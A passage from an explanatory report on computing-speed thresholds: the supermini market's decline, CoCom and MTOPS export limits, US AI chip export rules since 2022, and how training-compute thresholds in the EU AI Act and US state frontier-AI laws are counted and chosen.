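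Starting a computer company had also become much cheaper. A minicomputer company in 1970 had to design its own logic, memory and operating system. Bell joked that all a company now needed was a part-time president with a spreadsheet, someone to buy and assemble circuit boards, a programmer to load the Unix operating system, and one or two helpers. But he predicted that fewer than ten of the 100 or more companies making workstations (powerful desktop computers for engineers) would survive. Of the minicomputer ventures started between 1968 and 1972, only seven, about 8 percent, had survived in good health. Bell had left DEC by then for Encore Computer, a start-up that built machines from microprocessors, so he had an interest in the outcome.

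DEC had already heard some of this from IDC, which predicted in 1983 that the distinctions between micros, minis and small mainframes would be "melting" by 1988. IDC also thought the established vendors' customers might become more of a burden than an advantage, since a company selling expensive machines is reluctant to undercut them with cheaper ones.

In October 1989, five years after Bell's warning, Eugene Brooks of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, wrote that the best microprocessors were now faster than supercomputers on scalar programs, which work on one number at a time. He had compared a 40-megahertz Intel i860 chip with a Cray X-MP supercomputer on one such program, and the chip was faster even though its compiler (the software that translates programs for it) was still immature. Brooks wrote that nothing would "withstand the attack of the killer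 micros" and predicted that future supercomputers would consist of hundreds or thousands of mass-produced microprocessors.

Several people in the discussion objected that supercomputers were designed for vector programs, which apply the same operation to long lists of numbers. McCalpin had such programs that ran more than 100 times as fast on an ETA-10G supercomputer as on a leading microprocessor. He also doubted that chipmakers would ever supply the necessary connection to memory, because a vector unit has to move 24 bytes at every step, fetching two numbers and storing a third, and ordinary customers had no reason to pay for that. Eric Raymond, a programmer, had already answered this kind of argument by saying that speed goes "where the volume market is", because that is where companies earn the money to develop it.

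McCalpin was right about the machines of 1989, but Brooks had said that microprocessors would need a few more years to catch up on vector programs. According to Bell's history, clusters of microprocessors began to replace custom vector supercomputers in the mid-1990s. Superminis, though, had never had a Cray's advantage in vector work, so if a single chip could beat a Cray on scalar programs, a custom supermini processor had little left to offer.

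### Disks, memory and terminals

Superminis kept other advantages after microprocessors had matched their speed. Datapro's *DEC MicroVAX II* (1985) lists that machine's limits as 9 MB of memory, 1.8 GB of disk storage and 33 workstations (mostly terminals). The VAX 8600 of the same period could take 32 MB, 164 GB and 512 workstations. The 8600's processor was about five times as fast and it could take almost four times as much memory, but it could support over 15 times as many workstations and about 90 times as much disk storage. A bank with hundreds of clerks couldn't have replaced an 8600 with one MicroVAX II, and couldn't easily have replaced it with five.

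Customers cared about more than processor speed. Buchanan asked analysts at three research firms to rate how important several features would be for competition in 1993, on a scale of one to five. All three gave overall system performance a five, while MIPS averaged 3.67. The analysts also thought midrange machines were more reliable and secure than networks of personal computers. Existing software gave customers another reason to stay with midrange machines, and in August 1986 *All About Minicomputers* noted that many users had picked a system simply for the vendor's reputation.

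This explains why superminis kept selling for years after 1985, but the extra capacity didn't require a custom processor. It came from disk controllers, memory boards and the connections between them, all of which a manufacturer could attach to microprocessors. By 1988 many did, and some vendors sold such systems alongside their proprietary ones. Customers could also divide the work among several machines. In 1984 Bell had described how an organization could replace one shared computer with a network of desktop machines and separate "servers" for jobs such as storing files and printing. No single machine on such a network needed to support 512 terminals.

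### Sales and the leading vendors

Most forecasters did not foresee the downturn in the supermini market. In April 1984 *All About Superminis* reported that micros were taking business from small 16-bit minicomputers but that superminis felt "no similar pinch". It cited a forecast by Venture Development Corporation, a consulting firm, that supermini sales would triple from $1.6 billion in 1982 to $4.8 billion in 1986. By July 1985, according to *All About Supermini Systems*, the same firm was predicting growth of 45 percent a year through 1986. As late as September 1986, Datapro's *All About Supermini Systems* carried an IDC estimate that US shipments of medium-scale systems, mostly superminis, would rise that year from about 40,000 to 45,600.

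IDC's later figures showed that unit shipments of medium-scale systems had instead fallen by 21 percent in 1986. The two figures may not cover exactly the same market, but shipments clearly fell. Their total value still rose slightly, because vendors sold more of their largest machines. The average price per system must therefore have risen by at least 27 percent, as one would expect if cheaper computers were taking over the low end of the market.

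Datapro attributed the fall to multiuser supermicros, "many based on the new 80386 chip". The 80386 can't have caused much of it, since the first personal computers to use the chip went on sale only in the second half of 1986. Machines with earlier chips, such as the 68020 and DEC's own, are a more likely cause. The whole computer industry had also been in a slump since early 1985, which must account for some of the fall.

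DEC remained confident. Buchanan concluded in February 1989 that rumors of the midrange's death were "highly exaggerated", and cited a Dataquest forecast that unit shipments would grow by 15 percent a year until 1992. But Buchanan also recognized that nothing had affected midrange systems more than the 32-bit microprocessor, and expected that only DEC and IBM could keep growing on proprietary technology.

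Price wars among personal computer makers were spreading to midrange systems by August 1992, when The Christian Science Monitor published *Midsize Computers Seek Niche*. Prime had closed its hardware division and renamed itself Computervision, after its software business. Wang was trying to become a software company and filed for bankruptcy protection later that month. DEC and Data General were still making midrange hardware but had posted losses. Compaq, a personal computer maker, bought DEC in 1998.

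The midrange market outlasted most of the companies that had depended on it. In the same article, an analyst at the consulting firm Gartner Group predicted that this market, which then meant systems costing $25,000 to $750,000, would grow 8 percent a year to $125 billion in 1996. Even Data General had one line that was growing strongly, its Aviion servers, which ran on Motorola microprocessors.

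## Speed limits in export control law, from 1984 to today's chip rules

Unlike Datapro's definition of a supermini, the speed limits that Western governments set during the same years had legal force. Selling a faster computer to a restricted country without a license was a crime. As chips improved, officials had to keep revising these limits too, and each revision had to get past allied governments, rival departments or Congress.

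### CoCom and the 1984 accord

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, was an informal group of Western countries that kept a shared list of goods to withhold from the Soviet Union and its allies. It began in 1949 and met in Paris. In 1984 its 15 members were Japan and 14 NATO countries, including the United States. That July they agreed on new rules for computers, which took effect on January 1, 1985.

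The accord measured speed by processing data rate, or PDR, in millions of bits per second. PDR was roughly the number of instructions a computer carried out each second multiplied by the number of bits it handled at a time. A Tech Monitor news item equated a PDR of 550 with about 17 million instructions per second (MIPS) on a 32-bit RISC machine, which is close to the product of 17 and 32, 544. By the same rough conversion, the one-MIPS VAX-11/780 would have had a PDR of about 32.

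*Controls on Exports Of Some Computers Are Lifted by U.S* (Lachica, 1985) reported that exporters no longer needed a license for the slowest computers, those with a PDR below 2 and no more than 1.15 million bits of memory (about 144 kilobytes). These included the Apple II and Radio Shack's TRS-80. *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports* (Mann, 1985) described the treatment of faster computers.

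| PDR (millions of bits per second) | What a sale to the Soviet bloc required |
|---|---|
| Below 2, with little memory | No license |
| 5 to 15 | A license from the exporter's own government, which reported its sales to CoCom every month |
| 28 to 48 | A 30-day review by CoCom, which leaned toward approval if the buyer was suitable |
| 48 or more | The agreement of all 15 members, any of which could veto the sale |

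By the rough conversion above, the VAX-11/780 fell in the 28 to 48 band. The VAX 8600, about four times as fast, would have been far above 48.

Mann wrote that the accord generally eased controls on mainframes and personal computers but tightened them on superminis and software. He did not explain why. One possible reason is that superminis were especially useful to the Soviet Union. Soviet factories made working copies of DEC's PDP-11 and VAX, according to the National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991). Soviet engineers already had programs for such machines and knew how to run them.

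American officials disagreed about what the top band meant. The Defense Department had told reporters that 48 was a "red line", above which the accord effectively banned exports of mainframes. A Commerce Department official replied that "there is no such thing as the red line" and that CoCom had explicitly rejected the idea. Commerce conceded that there was a threshold in practice, but said it was informal and triggered closer scrutiny. The distinction probably mattered little to exporters, since a sale that any of 15 governments could veto was unlikely to go through. The two departments also disagreed about the band below. Defense said that any member could block a sale there, while Dan Hoydysh of Commerce said it was unclear what grounds a member could give or whether an objection amounted to a veto.

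Hoydysh complained more generally to Mann that the accord left more to interpretation than the previous rules had, because it used concepts such as "ruggedized" (built to survive rough treatment) and "user-programmable", which had "definitions in words, not in numbers". The accord exempted "embedded" computers, those forming an integral part of another product, up to a PDR of 28. But Hoydysh feared that the exemption would cover nothing under one reading of "embedded", because industry didn't build products that way.

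His colleague William Archey would not say whether computers rated between 5 and 15 could be exported freely. He said that depended on whether the machine was ruggedized, whether it had a hard disk and what equipment came with it. So an exporter could know a computer's PDR and still not know whether the sale was legal. American manufacturers worried that their government would read the vague parts of the rules more strictly than its allies did, and that they would lose sales to European and Japanese rivals.

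### From minicomputers to supercomputers

CoCom later raised its limit for the Soviet bloc from 48 to 78, and its limit for China from 285 to 550. Tech Monitor's item on the change is undated but probably from the late 1980s, since it mentions RISC chips, Unix workstations and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's trade organization, which dissolved in 1991. The new limit for China was high enough to allow most VAXes. It was also about seven times the Soviet limit, so the same computer could be restricted for a Soviet buyer but not for a Chinese one.

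The United States lifted export controls on most personal computers on August 15, 1989. AIP's *Removing Controls on PCs Revives Worries on Exports*, in *Physics Today*, reported that Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher had issued a "foreign availability finding", the legal step for decontrolling goods that buyers could get elsewhere. Seventy vendors in 11 countries outside CoCom sold similar machines, and factories in Czechoslovakia and Hungary were already assembling some. Mosbacher argued that dropping futile restrictions would strengthen the remaining ones. Defense Secretary Richard Cheney publicly objected that the Soviet military would gain "significant capabilities they do not now possess". Both men could have been right, since an army can still benefit from widely available computers.

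In June 1990 CoCom took many mass-market products off its list, and in 1991 it agreed on a shorter list that would take effect that September. According to Tech Monitor, the new list had half as many items and let Western companies sell minicomputers, personal computers and workstations to the Soviet Union, which dissolved in December. Also in 1991, Datapro folded superminis into a broad midrange category.

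Supercomputers remained under control, and officials had to define them too. The National Academies subpanel reported in 1991 that the US government drew the line at 100 million FLOP/s, and that experts expected desktop computers to pass it that same year. Because the rules required safeguards wherever a supercomputer went, this rising coverage would increase the number of sites to police from a few hundred to tens of thousands, more than any agency could manage.

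The subpanel suggested two ways to avoid fixed figures. Officials could control some percentage of the most powerful computers, as measured by standard tests, so that the threshold would rise automatically as the technology improved. They could also give each control an expiry date, which agencies could appeal. A product that cost $1 million or more might stay under control for ten years, and one that cost $4,000 or less might stay under control for two. The government kept using fixed figures but expressed them in a new unit.

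### Millions of theoretical operations

The new unit was MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), a Commerce Department rule, set out how to calculate it without running a program. An exporter first worked out a rate for each processing unit from the time it took to do arithmetic. For a unit that handled only fixed-point numbers (in effect, whole numbers), the rate was 1 divided by three times its addition time in microseconds, so a unit that took 0.1 microseconds per addition had a rate of about 3.3. The exporter then adjusted each rate for word length and combined the results for all the units in the machine.

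In the same rule, officials revised the instructions for the calculation and warned that this might change which computers counted as supercomputers. They could therefore change what the law covered without changing the figure in it.

Export rules always set more than one MTOPS limit. The 1994 rule raised the definition of a supercomputer from 195 MTOPS to 1,500, but it also set limits of 6 (for Iran and Syria), 260, 500 and 1,000, depending on the destination and the kind of license. The United States had wanted to define supercomputers at 2,000, but it needed the consent of Japan, the other main manufacturer, and Japan would accept no more than 1,500. The two countries had coordinated supercomputer exports since 1984.

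In 1993 the Commerce Department announced that it would raise the threshold below which computers could be exported without a license from 12.5 to 67 MTOPS. Tech Monitor reported that exporters had applied for 6,174 licenses for such machines, worth about $3.2 billion, since September 1992. The American Electronics Association, a trade group, had asked for a threshold of 210 MTOPS and called the concession far too small. By February 1994 the threshold for most destinations was 260 MTOPS.

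In 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to Tier 1 (Western Europe, Japan, Canada and a few others) needed no license. Tier 2 included South America, much of Southeast Asia and some former Soviet allies. Tier 3 countries, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan, were those where officials saw a risk that computers would end up in weapons programs. License applications for Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and North Korea, were likely to be refused. The table's levels, in MTOPS, come mainly from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). From 1999 on, its dates are announcement dates.

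| Date | Line | MTOPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Definition of a supercomputer | 195 |
| February 1994 | Definition of a supercomputer | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | License for Tier 2 | 10,000 |
| January 1996 | License for Tier 3 | 2,000 for military buyers; 7,000 for all others |
| July 1999 | License for Tier 3 | 6,500 for military buyers; 12,300 for civilians |
| February 2000 | License for Tier 3, civilians | 20,000 |
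| August 2000 | License for Tier 3 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | License for Tier 3 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | License for Tier 3 | 190,000 |

The first figure, 195, was the speed that defined a supercomputer, while the last, 190,000, was the speed above which a sale to a Tier 3 country needed a license. The last is about 974 times the first, or about one doubling a year for ten years, but the Tier 3 limits for civilian buyers give a fairer comparison. They grew by a factor of 27 between January 1996 and January 2002, or one doubling every 15 months. The growth was uneven, with the limit staying at 7,000 for three and a half years before two administrations announced five increases in two and a half years.

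Intel's Itanium chip reportedly prompted the January 2002 increase. One Itanium was rated at 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular server with 32 of them was rated at 190,000, exactly the new limit. If the report is right, officials set the limit to match a product that American companies wanted to sell. GAO, the congressional audit office, had already criticized the Clinton administration for this kind of reasoning. It found that the administration had based its increases on how widely available computers were, although no law or regulation defined "widely available", and had not established which military uses it needed to prevent.

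### The six-month delay

In 1997, Congress had made the speed limits slower to raise. Under that year's defense authorization act, an exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If the secretary of commerce, defense, state or energy objected within ten days, the exporter needed a license. American officials also had to check on each of these computers after delivery.

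The president could raise the 2,000 figure, but first had to report to Congress on the availability of such computers abroad, their possible military uses and the effect on national security. The new figure took effect six months after the report. If computer speeds double every year, they rise by about 41 percent in six months, so a figure that was right at the time of the report would be well out of date when it took effect.

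President Clinton sent Congress a report in July 1999 to raise the notice level to 6,500. On February 1, 2000, the administration announced that this level would apply and also announced the next one, 12,500, which took effect that August.

By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, three to six times the level Congress had written into the law. If nobody had raised that level, a company sending an office computer to India would have had to notify the US government and wait for an inspector. Even with the increases, inspectors were behind. A Commerce official testified in January 2002 that about 700 checks were outstanding, some of them on computers no longer fast enough to be controlled, while Chinese authorities had refused access to more advanced machines.

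Congress shortened the notification period to 60 days in October 2000, and the increase to 190,000 took effect about two months after its announcement. In January 2001, Clinton said he favored ending controls on high-performance computers because no meaningful standard for them existed, but that the 1997 law required him to keep the controls. In May 2003, the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the provisions.

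### Linked computers

By the 1990s a buyer could also avoid the limit by importing many slower computers, each legal, and connecting them to share the work. Raising the limit faster would not have solved this problem, because a speed limit on machines works only if a fast computer has to cross the border as one machine.

*High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994) examined how hard this was. Two American researchers and three Russians wrote it, and one of the Russians headed computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, a nuclear weapons laboratory. They wrote that manufacturers were making the main microprocessors in quantities of 100,000 or more, and that tens or hundreds of these chips would fit in a suitcase. Their clearest example was the transputer, a British microprocessor with built-in connections to other transputers. A program written for one could run unchanged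 on a network of them. Russian factories could make the necessary circuit boards, and putting several hundred of the chips together was "straightforward". Preventing this would have meant disabling connections built into the chip.

Still, they considered software a greater obstacle than hardware for systems with thousands of chips. Intel had built a parallel computer, the iPSC/860, from the same i860 chip that Eugene Brooks had tested against a Cray. Most of its parts were ordinary, but Intel had spent hundreds of person-years on the software that moved data around the machine, and the hardware was "all but useless" without it.

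The obstacle shrank as linking computers became routine. In 1999 a congressional committee led by Representative Christopher Cox reported that Chinese users were connecting less powerful American computers to get around their limits. The same year, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wrote that the ability to link ordinary computers undermined efforts to restrict computing power, even if governments could still control large single machines.

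The 1994 regulation denied one type of general license to an exporter who knew that the buyer would use the goods to build or improve a supercomputer. But a seller seldom knows what a customer will connect the goods to, and the customer might buy from several sellers.

In November 1995, Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart published *Building on the Basics*, a study of the whole policy that the Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned. As McLoughlin and Fergusson summarize it, the study found that faster computers, their spread around the world, new uses for them and the end of the Cold War had together made MTOPS a poor basis for export controls. For the short term, it recommended an upper and a lower threshold, based on militarily important applications and on accepting that governments could not control some technologies at all. This approach can no longer produce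 a threshold once computers that governments cannot control are fast enough for every militarily important application.

In 2000 and 2001, three more reviews, by GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, recommended abandoning MTOPS. GAO objected that MTOPS depended on the processor's clock rate and left out the time needed to fetch data from memory and the speed of connections between processors. Two systems with the same rating could therefore perform very differently. This is metric failure, which raising the limit does not correct. CSIS thought no other measure would do better, because high-performance computers were no longer mainly single machines.

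In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser group of governments that replaced CoCom in 1996, adopted another measure anyway, called "adjusted peak performance". It counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more, which are common in scientific work, and expresses the result in weighted teraflops, or trillions of operations per second. The United States switched to it in 2006. The new unit was simpler and closer to the one supercomputer builders used, but it was still a theoretical maximum. Critics had already said that a move to teraflops would merely replace one measure of relative speed with another.

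### Reasons for keeping the controls

The controls may still have been useful for some machines. The National Academies subpanel criticized fixed thresholds but wanted to keep restrictions on true supercomputers. Manufacturers made only tens or hundreds of each model, and the machines were too large to smuggle easily, so an inspector could find them. Owners also depended on the maker for repairs and upgrades, which the maker could withdraw if the owner misused the machine.

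Fast computers also had military value, though it was easy to exaggerate. American scientists designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules, and simulating a nuclear explosion is of little use without data from actual tests. But a country that has tested nuclear weapons, such as Russia or China, can use a fast computer to develop better ones with fewer tests, and so hide its progress.

A computer remains just as useful to a weapons designer when its price falls. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat an often-told story that engineers designed the F-22 fighter with a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS, about a quarter of the power of mass-produced Pentium systems a few years later. A foreign air force could presumably have done the same with 958 MTOPS in 2001. Governments raised the limits mainly because they could no longer stop anyone from getting such machines, and GAO criticized them for not assessing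 what they were giving up.

The effect of the controls is harder to judge. McLoughlin and Fergusson cite the "woeful" condition of Soviet-bloc technology after the Cold War as evidence that CoCom had worked. Goodman and his colleagues give more weight to the Soviet economic system and to factories that could not reliably make advanced chips. They also report that Soviet scientists had worked around slow computers with better mathematical methods, and that the Russians in their group considered this approach very successful for high-priority work.

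Results in individual cases were mixed. After Washington refused several licenses, Arzamas-16 evaded the rules and obtained 16 IBM computers. Russia moved them to a commercial computing center in the same town after two years of negotiation. China returned a Sun Microsystems computer that had reached a military institute in Changsha in 1997. In both cases, officials could identify and count the machines. Supporters of MTOPS argued more modestly that an imperfect measure was better than none and that officials could raise the limits as technology advanced.

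### AI chips since 2022

Computer speed became a major issue in export control again on October 7, 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The department's measure, now called total processing performance (TPP), is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,832, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a vendor's blog post. Like CoCom's processing data rate, TPP multiplies operations by bits, although the two count different operations. By that loose comparison, one H200 is over 300 million times as fast as the red line of 1985.

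The 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 on this scale and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. The second test was meant to account for linking, since a chip with slow connections is less useful in a large cluster. Nvidia's A100, at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, scored 4,992 and met both tests. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged only 400 gigabytes a second, and so fell outside the rule.

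A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to restrict a chip. It also added a test of performance per unit of chip area to catch smaller chips that buyers might combine. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which a second tier of controls began, but its fast memory made it good at running trained models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed an export license for the H20 as well.

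As far as the record shows, DEC and its rivals did not slow down their superminis to satisfy CoCom. Nvidia had a much larger incentive to design chips that stayed within the limit, because China was a huge market for a single kind of chip. The H20 also exposed a weakness in TPP, which measures only arithmetic, while a chip running a large model often spends much of its time waiting for data from memory.

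The next change loosened the rules. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that companies could sell the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China if they paid the government a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on January 15, 2026. Exporters still need a license, but for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, BIS now considers each application on its merits instead of presuming it will refuse.

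The MI325X performs about 1,300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 20,800. As with the Itanium server in 2002, the limit is just above a product that officials had decided to allow, but this time the rule names the product. The rule also sets conditions unrelated to speed. A company may ship no more than half as many units of a chip to China and Macau as it ships to American customers, an independent American laboratory must test samples, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

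A limit on each chip does not stop a buyer from combining chips or renting them. In January 2025, BIS tried to limit combined computing power through the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing plan. The rule let each recipient get up to 26,900,000 TPP of chips a year under a simplified procedure (Faegre Drinker, 2025), or about 1,700 H200s. In May 2025, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

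Companies headquartered in China needed a license to receive advanced chips, even at sites abroad, but they could still rent the use of chips in, say, Malaysia. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 addresses this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers that share work over a network count as one. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned customers, and it formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

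The new limit equals about 758 H200s. Unlike MTOPS, it applies to the combined power of many machines, wherever the operator bought them. However, it still restricts only speed, not how long a customer may compute. At 16 bits per operation, 12,000,000 TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. Running at full rated speed, the machines would reach 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for an AI model, in about 154 days. A real run would take longer, but a Chinese developer could finish it without exceeding the limit.

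The rule depends on what exporters know and on what counts as a linked data center, and both are open to the kind of dispute Hoydysh had about "embedded" computers. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, already advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Data centers that were over the limit when the rule appeared have 90 days to get a license, and BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027.

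## How training compute is counted and which laws use it

An exporter can find a chip's speed on its specification sheet, but a finished AI model contains no record of how many operations went into training it. The developer has to work out the total from the model's design or from the chips that trained it. Lawmakers and regulators have set thresholds on this total at 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 operations, but the thresholds do not all cover the same operations.

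### Counting from the model and from the chips

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain both methods. The first starts from the model, which is in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers split the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer runs the formula forward to make a prediction, then works backward to find out how to adjust each parameter. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and the backward pass takes about four. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, this gives:

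training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A dense model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the scale of a large model of 2024, therefore takes:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

This is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the 10^26 that American states use.

Because the formula multiplies size by data, a small model can have a higher compute total than a larger one. In the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens used about 1.3 × 10^23 operations, while a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens used about 7.5 × 10^22. The formula is approximate because it ignores the work of relating each token to the others in the same input, which becomes significant when inputs are very long. Many models also use only some of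 their parameters on each token, so a developer who entered the full number would get a total that is much too high.

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved

Suppose a developer runs 16,000 chips for 70 days. Each has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, the Commission's figure for Nvidia's H100, and achieves 40 percent of it on average. The total is again about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The share of peak speed achieved is the hardest of the four numbers for an outsider to know. Someone who guessed 50 percent instead of 40 would get about 4.8 × 10^25.

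A wrong guess about the share of peak speed that chips achieved matters most when the total is near a threshold. The Commission estimated the training compute of an image generator whose developer had reported using 200,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia A100s. Assuming the chips ran at 50 percent of a peak of 300 trillion operations a second, it calculated a total of about 10^23 operations, where it set the lower of the EU's two thresholds. At 45 percent, the total would have been about 9.7 × 10^22, just under that threshold.

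The Commission lets developers use either method, or another one, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer that reports 8.0 × 10^24 operations in good faith may therefore have used anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, and the top of that range is over the EU's higher threshold.

### The thresholds at the end of 2026

The table lists the main thresholds that governments have adopted, including one that is no longer in force.

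| Rule | Training operations | What crossing the line triggers | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 | Reports to the federal government | Signed October 2023; since revoked |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 | A presumption of systemic risk, which brings duties to notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | In application since August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
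| European Commission guidelines | More than 10^23, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Probable status as a "general-purpose" model, which brings duties to document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | July 18, 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Public reports on new models and reports of safety incidents; a published safety framework if the developer's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Signed September 29, 2025; in force since January 1, 2026 |
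| South Korea, AI Basic Act and decree | 10^26 or more | A plan for managing risks and measures to protect users | In force since January 22, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Much the same as in California | Signed December 19, 2025; amended March 27, 2026; in force from January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Much the same as in California, plus a yearly outside audit for developers with revenue over $500 million | Signed July 6, 2026; in force from January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |

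The dates for the state laws come from Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Korean number and date come from Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) and the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

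The EU amended its AI Act in 2026 but kept the 10^25 figure, as the current text in the European Commission's *Article 51* shows. The US government currently has no threshold of its own. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a recent order by President Trump sets up a voluntary scheme for "frontier models" and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide how much training compute qualifies a model as "frontier".

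In the EU, the threshold for general-purpose models is about 10^23 training operations, and the threshold for systemic risk is 10^25. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, mistakenly gives 10^25 as the general-purpose threshold. The Commission treats the lower figure as a first guess. It would not call a model that took 10^24 operations general-purpose if the model can only transcribe speech, because that is one narrow job. A model below 10^23 may still qualify if it can do many different things well.

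The 10^25 figure creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can try to rebut. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as test results and the number of users, according to a European Commission Q&A. The three American states instead made 10^26 part of their definition of a "frontier model", so a developer above that figure cannot avoid the law by showing that its model is harmless.

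South Korea's draft rules were broader. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a "compute-and-risk gateway" that applied to systems above 10^26 operations and to others officials designated as high-risk.

### Where the numbers came from

The reasons on record for the thresholds have more to do with which companies led the field and how much they were spending than with any danger that begins at a particular number of operations.

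The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the 10^25 threshold was meant "to capture the most advanced models". It cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training such a model cost tens of millions of euros. The Act defines the capabilities it covers relative to other models, as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission's guidelines confirm that this level is not fixed and will probably change as models improve. The drafters therefore represented a changing level with a fixed number, which could match it only for a while.

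The Commission based its 10^23 threshold on the preamble to the Act, which suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, is general-purpose. Officials looked at eight models with roughly a billion parameters and found that training them typically took 10^23 operations. Their first proposal, earlier in 2025, was 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Universities and other non-commercial groups had trained several of the models in the original sample purely for research. Officials decided that these did not represent the models the Act should cover, and raised the threshold tenfold. As with Datapro's surveys, the boundary depended on which examples the compilers thought belonged.

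The California Legislature published an analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53. In it, the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, argued that the bill would apply only to companies that had trained a model with 10^26 operations, and that these companies were "spending hundreds of millions of dollars" on their most advanced models. The threshold was ten times the EU's, and the spending was roughly ten times the EU's cost estimate. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may "pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and may need another law.

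Lawmakers also borrowed from one another. The 10^26 figure appeared in President Biden's 2023 order and then in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. New York used it in the RAISE Act, and Illinois modeled its law largely on those of California and New York. South Korean officials chose 10^26 after considering the American standard, although by then the US government had revoked the order that introduced it.

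SB 1047 had a cost test as well as a compute test. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, it covered a model only if the training run also cost more than $100 million at average market prices. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the first version of the RAISE Act had a similar test. A run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million when a dollar buys 10^18 operations. Once a dollar buys more than that, some models trained with more than 10^26 operations cost too little to be covered. New York dropped the cost test when it adopted California's definition, so its law will cover a run of this size however cheap it becomes.

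New York also changed how it decides which developers have the heaviest duties. The first version of the RAISE Act used spending on computation. The amended version uses revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A young company that has spent billions of investors' money on training but sold very little will therefore have only the lighter duties.

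### What goes into the total

The preamble to the EU's Act counts computation from all activities meant to improve a model before release. The Commission expanded this into a general rule that developers should count everything that contributed to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions. The American laws are much shorter. The New York State Senate (2026) text counts the first training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications" by the developer. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same wording, and Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) reports the same rule for California.

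In the table, "synthetic data" means training material that a model generates. In distillation, developers train a new, usually smaller model to imitate an existing "parent" model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and developers adjust it according to how well each attempt scores. A reward model is a separate model that scores the attempts.

| Computation | EU, for the 10^25 threshold | California, New York and Illinois |
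|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Yes | Yes |
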